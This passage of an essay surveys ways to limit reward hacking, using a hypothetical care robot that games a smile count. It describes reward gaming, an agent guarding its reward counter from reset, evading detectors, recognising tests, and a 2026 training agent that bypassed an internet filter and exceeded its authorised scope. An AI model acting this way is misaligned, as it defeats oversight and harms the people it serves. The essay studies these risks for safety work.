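The care robot could also search less hard for the highest smile count. In *Quantilizers*, Jessica Taylor (2016) proposed a system that starts from a base distribution of actions a trusted source would probably take and ranks them by expected score. It then picks an action at random from the top fraction, q, instead of taking the best one.

Suppose the trusted source is a record of how nurses spend an hour, and q is 10%. Each action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as it was among the nurses, and every other action becomes impossible. If one hour in 10,000 of the nurses' time contained something disastrous, the robot's risk is at most one in 1,000, even if all the disasters happen to score well. In general,

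expected harm ≤ (1 / q) × expected harm under the base distribution

This protection doesn't require the robot to know what the harm is. A wall of photographs is so rare among the things nurses do that it would stay rare. Few other protections directly limit the search for substitutes. Best-of-n sampling, which Gao and colleagues used in their experiments on over-optimisation, is similar because choosing the best of n answers makes any answer at most n times as likely as it was.

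The protection is only as good as the trusted source, and it weakens with use. A risk of one in 1,000 per hour becomes a 63% chance of at least one disaster over 1,000 hours. Applying the rule to whole plans avoids this, but good long plans are rarer among the things nurses do, so q has to be smaller, which loosens the limit. A record of what humans do is almost no help to a system meant to find a cure no human would have thought of.

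Another way to limit optimisation is to give the system drives that satiate, as hunger does after a meal. The robot might earn reward for the first 30 smiles each day and nothing after that. It would have no reason to cover the whole hospital in photographs. It could still get its 30 smiles from photographs in a few minutes, though, so satiation limits how far the robot pursues a mistaken value but does not correct the value.

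A satiated robot may also keep acting. If it is 99% sure that it has reached its target, it can increase its expected reward by checking the count again, or by stopping anyone from resetting it. Ring and Orseau's self-deluding agent, which received the maximum reward, still had a reason to protect its own code. A penalty for effort would help, since the robot would stop checking once the penalty for another check exceeded the expected gain. Having several drives that become urgent when neglected would also help, because a robot that spent all day guarding its smile count would fall behind on conversation, provided that designers had included conversation among the drives.

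### Training against the worst plausible objective

Designers who aren't sure which objective is right can train the system to do reasonably well on all the plausible ones. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start with a proxy and a trusted reference policy. They assume that the true reward has a known correlation, r, with the proxy in the situations that the reference policy encounters. Many reward functions fit that description. During training, an imaginary opponent picks the one that scores the system's current behaviour lowest, and the system learns to do better on it.

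The opponent's choice has an exact solution, so the system doesn't have to try the reward functions one by one. Let P be the average proxy reward of the new behaviour, on a scale where the reference policy averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and let D measure how far the new behaviour has moved from the reference policy. On the same scale, the true reward then improves by at least

r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

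With r at 0.4 and P at 2, the guarantee is about 0.34 if D is 4.25 but −0.12 if D is 5. The same gain on the proxy is therefore trustworthy only if the system achieved it while staying close to familiar behaviour.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with the one from *Correlated Proxies*, which trains on a single proxy and penalises departures from the reference policy. The reference policy scores 0 on true reward throughout:

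| Simulated task | True reward, earlier method | True reward, new method | Worst case, earlier method | Worst case, new method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic control | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Blood-sugar control | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language-model answers | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

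The worst-case scores use rewards chosen by the imaginary opponent, so the enormous negative numbers are not predictions of real harm. The system was also trained for that test, so the true rewards are a fairer comparison. On the pandemic task, the earlier method did worse than the reference policy and the new one did better, but the new method's caution reduced the true reward by about a quarter on traffic and about a third on language-model answers.

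The choice of r matters a great deal. In the traffic task, the researchers trained with values of r from 0.1 to 0.9. Of the eight settings up to 0.8, only 0.3 and 0.4 produced a system that beat the reference policy on true reward. They selected 0.3 by worst-case score, without looking at the true reward. This is encouraging, but a developer who guessed 0.6 would have done better to keep the reference policy.

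The method strongly penalizes anything the reference policy never does. The correlation doesn't cover such cases, so the opponent can make them arbitrarily bad. If the reference robot never ran a simulated patient, the trained one should avoid simulations entirely. It would also avoid a new treatment, because that would be unfamiliar too. But it is hard to detect that a case is new. The software that estimates this found no unfamiliar cases for any method in the pandemic and blood-sugar tasks, and Liu and colleagues suspect that it missed some.

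### Catching proxy gaming while it happens

When a protection fails without obvious signs, the failure is less dangerous if somebody notices it. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) built six automatic detectors and ran them on game-playing and simulated robotic systems. One compares the proxy reward with the true objective, another looks for strange sequences of actions, and another checks whether anything has interfered with the reward calculation. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes by hand and judged that 21.3% involved reward hacking.

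The detectors caught 81.7% of the hacking (recall), and 78.4% of their alarms were correct (precision). In 1,000 such episodes, about 213 would involve hacking. The detectors would catch 174 of these, miss 39 and raise 48 false alarms.

These figures depend on hacking being common, but in a robot that has already passed its tests, a hospital would most want to catch rare failures. If only 10 episodes in 1,000 involved hacking and the detectors were just as accurate, they would catch about 8 and raise about 60 false alarms. With about seven in eight alarms false, staff would soon stop checking them.

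Shihab and colleagues also tried to reduce the hacking, for example by rebalancing rewards and restricting behaviour. Together, their measures cut it by up to 54.6% but lowered performance by 9.1%. Starting from a rate of 21.3%, that would leave hacking in nearly one episode in ten. The researchers expect worse results in real use, partly because systems may learn to evade the detectors.

The main limitation is that the framework needs a clearly defined true objective. Games have one that the experts could agree on, such as finishing the level, but the ward does not. If the robot's makers had a reliable measure of the patients' contentment to compare with the smile count, they could train the robot on that measure instead. It can still be sensible to keep a measure for checking when it is too slow for training. A doctor's careful interview takes too long to use for rewarding every action,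 but it would expose a robot that was counting smiles in photographs.

### Rehearsing in a simulation

Developers can also test a system before giving it real power. *AGI Safety Literature Review* mentions the idea of continually monitoring an agent on simulated ethics tests, and the incidents described earlier show that tests find many crude faults. But tests can't easily show that a fault is rare enough. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a developer can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. A system that fails once in 2,000 decisions would have a 22% chance of passing all of them. If it then made 200 decisions a day on each of 500 wards, it would fail about 50 times a day.

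More tests would fix that if they resembled the real situation. The hardest objection is that the most dangerous situation can't be rehearsed. Developers want to know what a system does when it really could escape correction, but a test that gave it this power would no longer be a test. A simulated opportunity differs from the real one, and a model that can recognize when it is being tested may notice the difference.

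Rehearsal is still useful because failures are informative even when successes aren't. A system that accepts a simulated bribe is unlikely to be trustworthy with a real one. Developers can also rehearse smaller versions of the situation, where the system has real but limited power and people can repair the damage. It is unclear how well behaviour in these trials predicts behaviour with more power. In some experiments, the true reward rose with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed, so good early results may not continue as the system gains power.

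### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both have written policies that link safeguards to capability. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, relies on safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company had dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

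OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as High and Critical in cybersecurity. In September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to cross the Critical cybersecurity threshold. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. This separates the model's skill from its power to act, since ordinary users and testers use the same model but can do different things with it.

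Neither the framework nor the safeguards prevented the Hugging Face attack. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026).

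Later that month, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) described the company's decision to drop the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope and had kept acting when it should have stopped. OpenAI withheld it because of this behaviour, whereas it had limited GPT-6 Astra because of that model's capabilities.

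The pauses show that a large developer can stop, at least for weeks. But they came after the failures, when agents in tests and training already had the tools to cause them. A safety case would come first. It is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough. Engineers prepare one for a nuclear plant before anyone starts the reactor. A safety case for a training run would have to explain why the agents can't reach the internet, or why it wouldn't matter if they did. The people who want to start the run usually write the safety case, so it needs a sceptical reader with the authority to reject it.

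### Wait, proceed in steps, or go ahead?

Some people would withhold power until a system's values are shown to be reliable. Marklund and colleagues' proof that competence itself can make a fixed objective catastrophic supports this view, and so does Carey's result that one undetected error can make a whole system worse than useless. Waiting can also be reversed, unlike a catastrophe. But this standard of proof is a problem, because if some faults appear only when a system has real power, no amount of study beforehand will reveal them.

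Extending power in reversible steps answers that difficulty. The robot might first suggest, then act with a nurse watching, then act alone where mistakes are easy to undo. Each stage produces evidence for the next. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that people can keep correcting an incomplete proxy as long as the world doesn't change too fast between corrections, which supports this approach. It fails if a system behaves well at the earlier stages just so that it can reach the last one, or if a competitor skips the stages. It also requires people to take power back when the evidence is bad, which becomes harder once a hospital no longer has night staff on duty.

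In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that people should not wait for reliable values. He thinks no generally intelligent agent could be perfectly safe, because the qualities that make it useful, such as creativity and the ability to set its own goals, also let it deceive and disobey. A robot nursing-home attendant without those qualities, for example, would need constant instruction. He thinks people should expect, at most, behaviour that almost everyone finds acceptable almost always, which is about what they expect from decent people and trained animals. He would teach agents values from the beginning, in stages that match their growing abilities, instead of adding values to a finished model.

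The comparison with people sets a reasonable standard, but it is misleading as reassurance. Societies tolerate imperfect people partly because each person has limited reach, sleeps, can be arrested and depends on others. A system that runs as thousands of copies has few of these limits unless somebody imposes them. Minai himself doubts that monitoring will keep up with such agents and calls kill switches "both counterproductive and futile". He concludes that people must accept the risk or hope that true general intelligence never arrives. If he is right about the switches, the case for accepting imperfect values is much weaker, because human institutions rely on checks of this kind.

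Others want to build such systems soon because delay would leave patients without a tireless attendant or a cure they could have had, and because a careless developer may take the lead if a careful one waits. Anthropic's revised policy gives some weight to the argument about competitors. To put the argument about patients in numbers, suppose advanced AI has a 10% chance of causing an irreparable disaster if developers go ahead now, and a year's delay loses 1% of the eventual benefits. If the year reduces the risk to 7%, waiting preserves 0.93 × 0.99, or about 92% of the expected benefits, compared with 90% for going ahead. If it reduces the risk only to 9.5%, waiting preserves 89.6%, slightly less than going ahead.

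People who agree on how valuable a cure would be and how bad a disaster would be can still disagree about whether to wait. Much depends on how quickly research during the delay would make learned values more reliable, or at least make it easier to tell when they aren't. If nobody does that research, patients wait a year longer and the risk stays the same.
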